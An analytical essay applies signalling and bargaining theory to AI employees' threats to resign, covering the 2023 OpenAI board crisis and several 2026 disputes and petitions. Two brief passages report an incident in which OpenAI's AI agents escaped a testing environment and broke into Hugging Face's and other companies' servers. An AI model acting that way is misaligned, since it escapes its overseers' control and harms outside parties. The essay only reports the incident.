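| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied hands costs made the threat more believable than no cost at all only when they were high. Low costs of these kinds may have failed because a weak signal suggests that its sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. If boards react the same way, an executive who gives up a minor privilege in protest may gain no credibility.

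The results should be treated with caution. When the cost is zero, all four signals are the same threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost, so the wording of the descriptions clearly mattered a lot. The participants also had nothing at stake.

An earlier study, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), did give players something at stake. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts. But players who received a threat were no more likely to give way when it was backed by a sunk cost. The cost was low, at 2 out of 10, though in theory high enough to separate high-resolve players from low-resolve ones. About half of the players who received a costless threat gave way (51% online and 56% in the laboratory).

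People can also trust a message too much because it took effort to send. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), participants made promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. A board may likewise be impressed by a long, anguished letter that a bluffer could have written just as easily.

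These findings weaken any claim that a costly act will reliably change a board's mind. An employee can bear all the losses of resigning and still fail to persuade the directors, particularly if they don't know what those losses are.

### From a private hint to a final departure

The acts available to a single employee differ both in what they cost at once and in how hard they are to reverse. In rough order of strength, they are:

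| Act | Cost at once | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Privately hinting at leaving | Almost none | A denial |
| Publicly threatening to leave | Strained relations at work | Public embarrassment |
| Resigning with a chance of returning | A few days' pay and the risk of losing the job for good | A request to come back, which the company may refuse |
| Leaving for good | The job and any unvested shares | Usually impossible |
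| Leaving for good and giving up vested shares | The job and wealth already earned | Usually impossible |

According to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October 2023. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Sutskever then told several directors he might quit, which they took as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer called it "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit. Both accounts could be honest if he mentioned leaving without making it a condition. A private hint is a weak signal because the speaker can easily disown it, so the directors had little reason to treat one as proof of what he would do.

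Brockman went much further on 17 November, giving up a job he could have kept. The board had announced that he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. Hours later he wrote in a public post, "based on today's news, I quit" (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). Both he and Pachocki resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so their resignations are better evidence of conviction than they would have been three days later, when Microsoft was publicly inviting staff to join it.

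Brockman and Pachocki both returned to OpenAI after Altman did, and a resignation that might be reversed is weaker evidence of sincerity than a final one. Suppose that someone who resigns has an 80% chance of getting the job back if the board holds firm, and that by leaving for good a committed person would lose 1 and a bluffer 10. By resigning, the committed person then loses 0.2 on average and the bluffer 2, so resigning proves sincerity only if being believed is worth between 0.2 and 2. If it is worth 5, a bluffer will resign too and ask to come back if that fails. When they resigned on the Friday evening, Brockman and Pachocki could not know how likely they were to get their jobs back. The less likely they thought it was, the stronger the evidence that they were sincere.

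Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, accepted a much larger risk. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company, although he believed this would cost him his vested shares, which by his own account made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists exposed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity. This spared him the loss, but his refusal was just as informative, because the strength of a signal depends on what the sender expects to lose when sending it.

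### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of public posts. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He accused both of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

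Coxon was leaving a company that was reportedly planning to list its shares within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. How much leaving cost him depends on how many of his shares had vested. He also attacked two of the most attractive employers in his field, which probably hurt his other job prospects. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, and it counts against the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because a sincere person can be mistaken about a technology.

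Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (see also Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that the more senior employees are more concerned.

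Their posts are weak evidence of whether they would ever leave. Agreeing with someone who has resigned requires much less sacrifice than resigning, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Soon after they posted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), he also published a plan to keep building. Hubinger and Marks may not have known that he would respond this way, but they worked for a company that has long advertised its concern about safety, so they probably expected at most a mild penalty.

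However, the statements of those who stayed may be better evidence of the facts than Coxon's departure. Hubinger was in a good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan for alignment, and admitting that it did not could hardly help the company sell shares. Warnings of enormous power might attract investors, but that is a stronger reason to doubt the claim that AI could kill everyone than to doubt the admission that nobody at the company knew how to prevent it.

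An observer can also learn something from an employee's decision to stay. Someone who sees a serious risk of extinction and keeps working at the company might believe that the work reduces the risk, or might value the job more than the principle. Coxon described the first view as common at Anthropic, where staff reason that no competitor would be as responsible. An observer cannot tell from the posts which motive was stronger. paddo concludes that Coxon and Amodei had never disagreed about the facts. If so, even perfect proof of Coxon's sincerity would have given Amodei little reason to change course, because Amodei already accepted much of Coxon's argument.

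### When the employer punishes speech

An employer can turn cheap talk into a costly signal by punishing it, but a large enough penalty silences everyone. Suppose that ten employees have serious safety concerns and value speaking up at 8, while 30 have minor grievances and value it at 3. With no penalty, all 40 speak and only a quarter of the complaints are serious. With a penalty of 5, only the ten speak, so the board can take every complaint seriously. With a penalty of 9, nobody speaks, and the board cannot tell whether anything is wrong.

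In practice, the penalty can also silence employees with serious concerns, because they may have a family to support or a visa that depends on the job. If five of the ten people would lose 9 from dismissal instead of 5, those five stay silent. The board then hears from the people who would lose least by speaking, and may miss some of the most important information.

Helen Toner faced a milder penalty as a director of OpenAI. In October 2023 she and her co-authors published a paper about costly signals in AI at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. They praised Anthropic for delaying a product release, which is a costly signal if the delay loses revenue. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Altman phoned Toner to complain that the paper could cause problems, and later told executives by email that he had reprimanded her. Toner called the paper merely academic and offered to write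 an apology to the board. The praise was more informative coming from a director of a rival company than from an outside academic, who could have published it without penalty, but the episode also gave other directors a reason to keep such opinions to themselves.

The penalty was far heavier in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

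OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

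The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press and wrote that they had followed the company's norms as they then stood:

- Korbak's job included close contact with METR. He said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
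- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter describes this work as coordinated with board members and senior executives, and adds that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

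Neither account is conclusive. The researchers had reputations to protect and would probably have denied serious misconduct even if they had committed it. They had also already lost their jobs, so they risked less by writing the letter than someone still at OpenAI would have. But they gave details that the company could check and contradict. OpenAI gave outsiders almost nothing to check, although it may have had legal reasons for this. In 2023, its outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said about Altman's removal.

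OpenAI lost expertise and drew bad publicity by dismissing the three researchers. Accepting those losses showed that it was willing to punish employees, but not what it was punishing them for. If OpenAI's account is right, employees who handle information properly can still raise safety concerns without fear, but if the researchers' account is right, they can't. Wang warned those who remained that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

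Unclear rules are especially damaging here. A worried employee has a safe way to speak if the company punishes only leaks and lets staff report concerns internally. But staff who cannot tell which conversations will get them dismissed may avoid even those the company wants them to have, such as answering an auditor's questions. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organizations.

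The researchers also tried to hold OpenAI to a public commitment. On 12 September, Altman had promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. A promise like this is a tied hands signal, since OpenAI suffers only if it breaks the promise. How much it suffers depends on whether anyone notices and objects. The researchers made it harder for OpenAI to back out quietly by repeating the promise in public, but the people best placed to notice a breach are the employees and auditors who depend on OpenAI for their access.

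### What a resignation gives up

Resignation may not be an employee's strongest move, because a threat to leave has force only while the company still has something to lose. Suppose a company values keeping a researcher at 4 units. While she is deciding, it should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to keep her. Once she has left for good, a concession would not bring her back. Her resignation may prove that she was sincere, but by then the company no longer has a reason to bargain with her.

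A final resignation is hard to fake, but it can be less useful as leverage because it leaves nothing to negotiate. Brockman could return after resigning, which made his resignation weaker proof of commitment but meant the board could still gain something by giving way.

A person who leaves also loses access to information and any vote they held. OpenAI's board shrank from nine directors to six during 2023, and according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the remaining directors clashed with Altman over who should fill the three empty seats. Whatever Sutskever had said about quitting, he was still a director in November and cast one of the four votes to dismiss Altman, which he could not have done if he had left the board in October.

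Leaving does open other ways to exert influence. Coxon could criticize Anthropic without fear of dismissal, and within two days Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed his concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A departure may also make like-minded colleagues' threats more believable, because it shows the company that at least one such person was willing to leave. But if the most committed people leave first, those who remain are on average less willing to follow, and the company has more reason to treat their next threat as a bluff.

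## Threats by a whole staff to resign

A board can usually withstand the loss of one researcher, but losing several hundred at once could close the company. No employee can cause that alone, so each has to guess what the others will do. An employee who threatens to resign may intend to follow through only if most colleagues leave too.

### Why each departure depends on the others

In the earlier example, the staff acted as a single player. After a refusal they got 5 for staying and 2 for leaving, so their threat was a bluff. Suppose instead that each employee decides separately. A company that has lost most of its researchers is a poor place to work, and its shares may be worthless, so let staying be worth 5(1 − x), where x is the fraction of colleagues who leave. Leaving is still worth 2.

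| Share of colleagues who leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 40% | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

An employee does better by leaving only if more than 60% of colleagues leave, so 60% is the tipping share. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because people do best by doing what they expect most others to do. It has two stable outcomes: everyone stays and gets 5 if they expect the others to stay, or everyone leaves and gets 2 if they expect a walkout. In a walkout, nobody could do better by remaining alone.

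Staff who would all rather stay together could still all resign if they came to expect a walkout. A board that considered only what they wanted as a group would miss this risk and call their threat a bluff.

A better job offer lowers the tipping share. If leaving is worth w, the tipping share is 1 − w/5. It is 20% when w is 4, and when w is above 5, employees leave whatever the others do. The tipping share is lower still if people want to keep working with their old team, because leaving then becomes more attractive with each colleague who goes.

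### How global games choose between the outcomes

When leaving is worth between 0 and 5, both outcomes are possible, so this model cannot predict which will happen. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced a way to choose between them, called a global game. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin then used it to study currency crises, in which speculators attack a currency only if they expect enough others to do the same.

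The method drops the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs exactly. Instead, each employee has a private, slightly wrong estimate of what leaving is worth. Someone whose estimate is above 5 will leave whatever the others do. Someone whose estimate is just below 5 knows that about half of the others have higher estimates, and that many of them will leave. Staying is then worth less than 5, so this employee leaves too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates. It also works upward from people whose estimates are so low that they would stay even if everyone else left.

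Both lines of reasoning lead to the same cutoff. An employee whose estimate is at the cutoff expects half of the others, on average, to be above it and leave. Staying is therefore worth 2.5 on average, and since this employee is indifferent between staying and leaving, leaving must also be worth 2.5. The staff stay if leaving is worth 2 and walk out if it is worth 4, even though at 4 they would all be better off staying together. In this example, a walkout happens when the tipping share is below one half.

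Morris and Shin also found that this result holds only if people's private information is precise enough compared with public information. When public information is very precise, both outcomes become possible again, and the outcome depends on what people expect of one another. An open letter with a running count of signatures is public information of this kind.

### What a running count does

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public letter makes the number of signers common knowledge, because every signer can see the count and knows that colleagues can see it too. A confidential survey that found 70% of staff ready to leave would not create common knowledge, even if each employee privately learned the result, because none could be sure that the others had seen it. A public threat to resign can therefore give colleagues a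 reason to leave even when it is cheap talk to the board.

On the Saturday night after Altman's dismissal, before anyone had written a letter, most OpenAI employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for him and Brockman. The newsletter SemiAnalysis called it "the night of a hundred hearts". By Monday, each of these employees had good reason to think that hundreds would sign a letter.

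Signing also becomes safer as more employees sign. A company can dismiss three employees, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, but it can't dismiss 700 and keep operating. Eventually it becomes risky not to sign, because if the dismissed chief executive seems likely to return, the few who haven't signed stand out as people who did not ask for him back.

Late signatures on a letter threatening mass resignation are weak evidence of who would leave. Suppose that 30% of 770 employees are leavers, who would go whatever the others did. The rest are stayers, who would remain if most colleagues did. While the list is short and signing is risky, 40% of the leavers and 5% of the stayers sign. This gives about 92 leavers and 27 stayers, so 77% of the early signers are leavers. Once the number of signatures is climbing fast, 95% of the remaining leavers and 90% of the remaining stayers sign. Only 22%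 of these late signers are leavers. The finished letter has about 712 names, or 92% of the staff, though only 30% would leave regardless of the others.

But if 30% leave, the rest might follow. If leaving is worth 2 to the rest, their tipping share is 60%, and they stay. If it is worth 4, their tipping share is 20%, and they all leave too. A board facing such a letter should therefore find out what jobs the less committed signers could get, because it cannot tell from the number of names alone whether they would follow.

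### The letter of 20 November 2023

OpenAI staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that the way the board removed the two men had "undermined our mission and company", as quoted in Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow*.

The letter's wording left its signers some room to retreat. According to theSkimm, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions at its new subsidiary "should we choose to join". The outlet still took the letter to mean that they would leave if the board refused. The choice of words probably mattered little. Signing did not end anyone's employment, and a signer who stayed would have suffered little embarrassment if hundreds of others had stayed too. The letter was therefore a weak tied-hands signal, although a public threat by one named employee might have been a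 strong one.

Nadella announced at about 3 a.m. New York time that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reports that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed by late that morning. The total later reached some 700 out of about 770. Most of the first 500 therefore signed overnight, before they could have seen an employment contract from Microsoft.

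Murati's and Sutskever's signatures were more informative than most. Murati was opposing the people who had made her interim chief executive three days earlier. By signing, Sutskever admitted that his vote to dismiss Altman had been a serious mistake and called for his own removal as a director. Only three directors now supported the decision, and employees who had wondered whether the board knew something damning about Altman could see that one of its members had changed his mind.

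Shontell also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft the letter, but named neither the firm nor a source. Venture investors would have been among the biggest losers from a mass move to Microsoft. Their stakes in OpenAI might have become worthless, and they could not have backed a new company led by Altman and Brockman, as they had been prepared to do, if the two worked inside Microsoft. They would still have wanted the board to believe that the move would happen. If the claim about the drafting is true, it does not show that the signers were insincere, since they still had to decide whether to sign, but it would make the letter weaker evidence of what employees would have demanded without outside help.

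### Was it a bluff?

Business Insider interviewed current and former OpenAI employees shortly afterwards. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes a former employee who was still in contact with the staff: "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." A current employee described Microsoft as "the biggest and slowest" of the large technology companies, and many employees were relieved they did not have to go there.

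The interviews also gave financial reasons to doubt the threat. Sohail reports in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years. At those figures, equity made up more than 60% of annual pay. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match employees' pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the OpenAI equity they would lose. Sohail adds that some employees had felt pressure to sign.

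However, the equity that employees would have lost by resigning is weaker evidence of a bluff than it looks. They had been about to sell shares in a tender offer, and Shontell judged that sale "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. If the board had finally refused, employees who stayed would therefore have lost the sale too, and perhaps most of the value of their shares. The money gave them a strong reason to want Altman back, but it would have given them much less reason to stay after a refusal.

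Brockman, Pachocki and, according to SemiAnalysis, the senior researcher Szymon Sidor had already quit. Brockman testified in 2026 that several others left with him and that they began planning a new company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. A startup inside Microsoft became an option only after Nadella called him. A handful of resignations is far short of a 60% tipping share, but others might have followed these people.

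DailyAI also reports that, according to insiders, employees were ready to resign but meant to look for work at other AI startups. If so, they were largely bluffing about joining Microsoft, but not about leaving OpenAI. This would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft and Altman, who might have received far fewer people than the letter suggested, but less to the board, which would have lost its researchers either way. Employees going to different companies might have left more slowly, however, because each would have needed a separate offer, and the board would have had time to persuade some of them to stay.

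None of these reports reliably estimates how many signers would have left. The interviews were few and anonymous, and took place after the staff had won. Employees who had just kept their jobs at OpenAI had reason to say that they had never wanted to work elsewhere. Those who said they had been ready to leave may have wanted to seem loyal to Altman, who was running the company again.

Most plausibly, few signers wanted to go to Microsoft, but many would have left OpenAI if they had seen others leaving. An employee in a coordination game can honestly hold both positions. Fortune (2023) concluded within days that the threatened loss of talent had ended the standoff. That can be true whatever the signers privately intended, because the directors gave in before the threat was tested.

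### Money, mission and the superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the November standoff to argue that OpenAI protected its mission from shareholders, by limiting their power, but not from its employees and Microsoft. The company paid both partly in equity, which made them superstakeholders who wanted profit as much as shareholders did and had more leverage.

According to the chapter, ordinary workers often suffer when a company pursues profit alone, because it can raise profits by holding down wages or cutting jobs. Workers who receive only a salary also gain little if a risky strategy succeeds and may be laid off if it fails. Equity gives workers a share of the gains, and AI researchers had little to fear from failure because demand for their skills was so strong that they could quickly find other jobs. They therefore had reason to want their company to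 take profitable risks that a safety-minded board might refuse.

The interviews offer some support for this account. One OpenAI employee who wanted Altman back, quoted by DailyAI, said he was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

In calm times, equity makes a threat to leave less believable, because someone who would forfeit valuable shares by resigning has a good reason to stay. But in November 2023 it strengthened the staff's position, because the board's decision had put the value of the shares in doubt. Equity also helped make the walkout a coordination game, because shares in a developer lose value with every researcher who leaves. An employee paid only in cash would have had less to lose from colleagues' departures and less reason to follow them.

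Signers could also have acted out of concern for the mission. An engineer who owned no shares and cared only that advanced AI should benefit everyone could have sincerely concluded that the mission needed OpenAI intact, and signed. OpenAI had some of the best models and researchers in the world, and a charter that put its mission first. If it fell apart, its researchers would scatter to companies with no such charter, or move together to Microsoft, whose shareholders expect a profit. If the threat failed, joining most of the team at Microsoft might still have seemed more useful than staying at a company with almost nobody left.

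It is impossible to tell from the letter which motive was stronger, since people with either motive signed the same letter. The signers said the board had undermined both their mission and their company. Sutskever's change of mind is some evidence of a motive other than money, since he had been willing to risk the company's value on the Friday and now wanted the team reunited. However, Brockman wrote in his resignation post that he still believed in the mission of creating safe artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune, and he was soon planning a new company. He evidently thought he could pursue the mission outside OpenAI, so it is hard to argue that everyone who wanted Altman back saw the company as indispensable.

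A better test would be a case in which profit and safety conflicted. *Amoral Drift* predicts that employees with large equity stakes will then push for profit. It suggests giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents occur, but warns that safety is hard to measure and that some harms may appear long after the shares have vested. This plan would not have removed the staff's financial motive in 2023, because any shares they were due to receive would still have lost value when the board's decision alarmed investors. Cash pay would weaken the motive, but startups seldom have enough cash to compete for scarce researchers.

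### The 2026 campaign over Brockman's donations

In 2026, OpenAI employees campaigned, without threatening to resign, for a change that seemed to run against the company's commercial interests. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future expected another $25 million from the couple in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Some employees saw the gifts as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

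According to an employee who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May to explain OpenAI's links to the super PAC Leading the Future. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview. Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more "at this time". His message became public only at the end of September.

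Employees could point to results in state politics too. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its employees expressed disappointment, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI later gave last-minute backing to a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about such changes. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's positions ultimately depended on how quickly the technology was advancing.

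The staff's influence on Brockman is also uncertain. His message is good evidence that their discomfort mattered to him, but he was writing to the people he wanted to reassure. The second payment was already overdue by April, before the May meeting, so either earlier complaints had reached him or he had been hesitating for other reasons. The public had turned sharply against AI and data centers, and the super PAC had become so unpopular that an association with it could hurt a politician, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

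In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. Mission Local found that just two OpenAI workers had given it $205,000, so if this was the same money, very few people bore the cost. Such a gift is a sunk cost signal. It came after Brockman's message to staff, so it cannot explain why he sent the message, but it may have made it more awkward for him to change his mind.

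The campaign achieved less than the headlines suggest. Brockman did not get back the first $25 million, and Leading the Future had also received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Employees could show OpenAI's statement to congressional staff, as one researcher pointed out, but they had little means of checking it. Transformer reports that Lehane had advised on the creation of Leading the Future, and that in May the head of an affiliated organization had described OpenAI as one of its funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

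Employees could win concessions without threatening to leave, partly because their employer already knew they could go. Competition for talent had driven pay for a few researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, often with favorable vesting schedules, which reduce what a person forfeits by resigning. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. An employer can't call a bluff when nobody has made a threat, and it has to guess how many people would leave.

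The 2026 demand was also easy to grant. In 2023, the staff asked the directors to give up their seats and reverse their most important decision. In 2026, they asked for a public statement, a different position on some bills, and restraint in how one executive spent his own money. Even a small risk of losing valued researchers could justify such modest concessions.

The campaign is evidence against the strongest version of the superstakeholder argument. OpenAI's staff still had large financial interests in the company, yet some of them pushed for stricter laws and spent their own money on the cause. The evidence is limited because a few outspoken researchers may differ from their colleagues, and the laws may not have threatened the value of their shares much. Still, it suggests that employees can pull a developer toward safety as well as profit.

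### Petitions that ask other people to act

Employees of competing companies can also address the government together. Earlier in 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which US defense secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to label a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped certain limits on classified uses of its models. The signers accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted by Engadget. The letter describes a coordination game, in which each company can refuse more safely if it expects the others to refuse. Companies in such a game need assurance that the others will refuse, and Altman offered it, though only as a statement, when he told OpenAI's employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

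More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition on slowing automated AI development, within a day of its publication. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and they did not threaten to resign.

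The problem they described is harder to solve than that of organizing a walkout. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 4 and one that slows down alone gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, even if it is certain the other will slow down.

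A running count can start a walkout by changing what employees expect of one another, but getting the labs to slow down also requires changing their payoffs. If outsiders could detect a lab that broke an agreement to slow down, and impose a penalty of 2, racing alone would be worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from keeping to the agreement. Verification tools like those the petitioners requested could make such a penalty possible.

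Signing the petition took little courage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Yet *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a count from the evening of 28 July of only 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab. These were about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's workforce, as estimated from LinkedIn. By contrast, about 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter. The difference does not mean that few people agreed with the petition, because its organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and employees had no immediate financial reason to sign and nothing to fear if they did not.

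Broad wording helped attract signers who disagreed about how serious the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" understated the threat. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that one was already necessary. Softer wording gains signatures, but it makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes or would give up.

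OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition almost immediately. The day after it was published, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the petitioners. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The petition may have encouraged the sponsors, but so may OpenAI's disclosure, a week before the petition, that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The endorsements did not commit any lab to slow down, and the petitioners had named no penalty if the government ignored them.

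## Offers to hire another company's staff

Employees' threats to leave are more credible when another company has offered to hire them. How much the offer helps depends on what they would get by staying and on whether the other company would keep its word. Within three days of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, although Microsoft's chief executive later testified that hiring them was not what he wanted.

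### The outside option principle

Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing 100 and both lose by delay. They settle on 50 each. If one of them then receives an outside option worth 30, the split stays the same, because that party would not give up 50 to take 30 and the other can ignore a threat to leave. A common rule of thumb called splitting the difference would instead give the holder of the option 65, which is the 30 plus half of the remaining 70. If the outside option is worth 70, the threat is credible. The other party then has to concede 70 to prevent a departure, but no more, because the holder cannot get more elsewhere.

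Under the outside option principle, an outside offer affects a bargain only if it is better than what the person would get without it. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the principle in a laboratory experiment in 1989 and found that it predicted people's agreements better than splitting the difference did. Muthoo (2000) applies it to pay in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. An employee who earns £65,001 cannot get a raise by showing the employer an offer of £65,000, because both know that the employee would rather stay.

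Evidence from workplaces fits the principle but does not prove it. *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2025) surveyed nearly 10,000 full-time workers and found that they turned down most outside offers. *The Response of Wages to Rejected Offers* (Guo, 2023) found that rejecting an offer had no significant effect on a worker's current salary. The principle predicts this if most rejected offers were worse than the worker's current job, but the same result would appear if employers never matched offers. AI researchers may also be unusual. According to Equitable Growth's *New research highlights the necessity of improving wage standards*, a study of workers in Washington state found that bargaining had small effects on pay overall, concentrated among high earners, who are better able to use their outside options.

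Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993) found that laboratory behavior largely contradicted game-theoretic predictions, although it did shift in the predicted direction. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and those with one seemed to expect it. A board with no alternative to its current staff might also demand too much.

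The principle also assumes that the outside offer is fixed, but a company hiring a whole team will usually bargain over the terms. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller who has one indivisible good and bargains with two possible buyers in turn. The seller could be a team of researchers that will move only as a unit. If one company values the team at 100 and another at 70, the principle predicts that the team will join the first company for 70. Abreu and Manea prove that when everyone is very patient, any price from 50 to 100 can also be an equilibrium. The price is low if everyone expects the team to return to the same company after a failed round of talks, because the two companies then barely compete. It is high if the first company fears that refusing would cause delay by sending the team to bargain with the second. An offer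 still under negotiation therefore gives the team less certain leverage than a fixed one.

### Staying under leaders the staff reject

To be worth taking, an outside offer only had to be better than staying at OpenAI if the board refused the staff's demand. Staff would then have been working for a company whose directors they had publicly denounced, without the chief executive they wanted and perhaps without many of their colleagues. An employee who fails to get a raise, by contrast, goes back to the same job at the same pay.

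Suppose an employee valued working at OpenAI under Altman at 10 and working at Microsoft at 4. A week before the dismissal, the employee could not have used a Microsoft job offer to win concessions from OpenAI, because a threat to leave would not have been credible. If the board's refusal to take Altman back reduced the value of staying to 3, the same offer would make the threat credible.

The staff could also win more than their outside option was worth. When two parties divide 100, a party with an outside option of 70 gets 70. But a board cannot reinstate part of a chief executive, so it could not keep the staff by offering slightly more than 4. It had to give them 10 or lose them. A board in this position might do better to look for concessions it can adjust, such as retention bonuses or an independent investigation of the dismissal, which might make staying worth more than 4 without reversing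 the decision.

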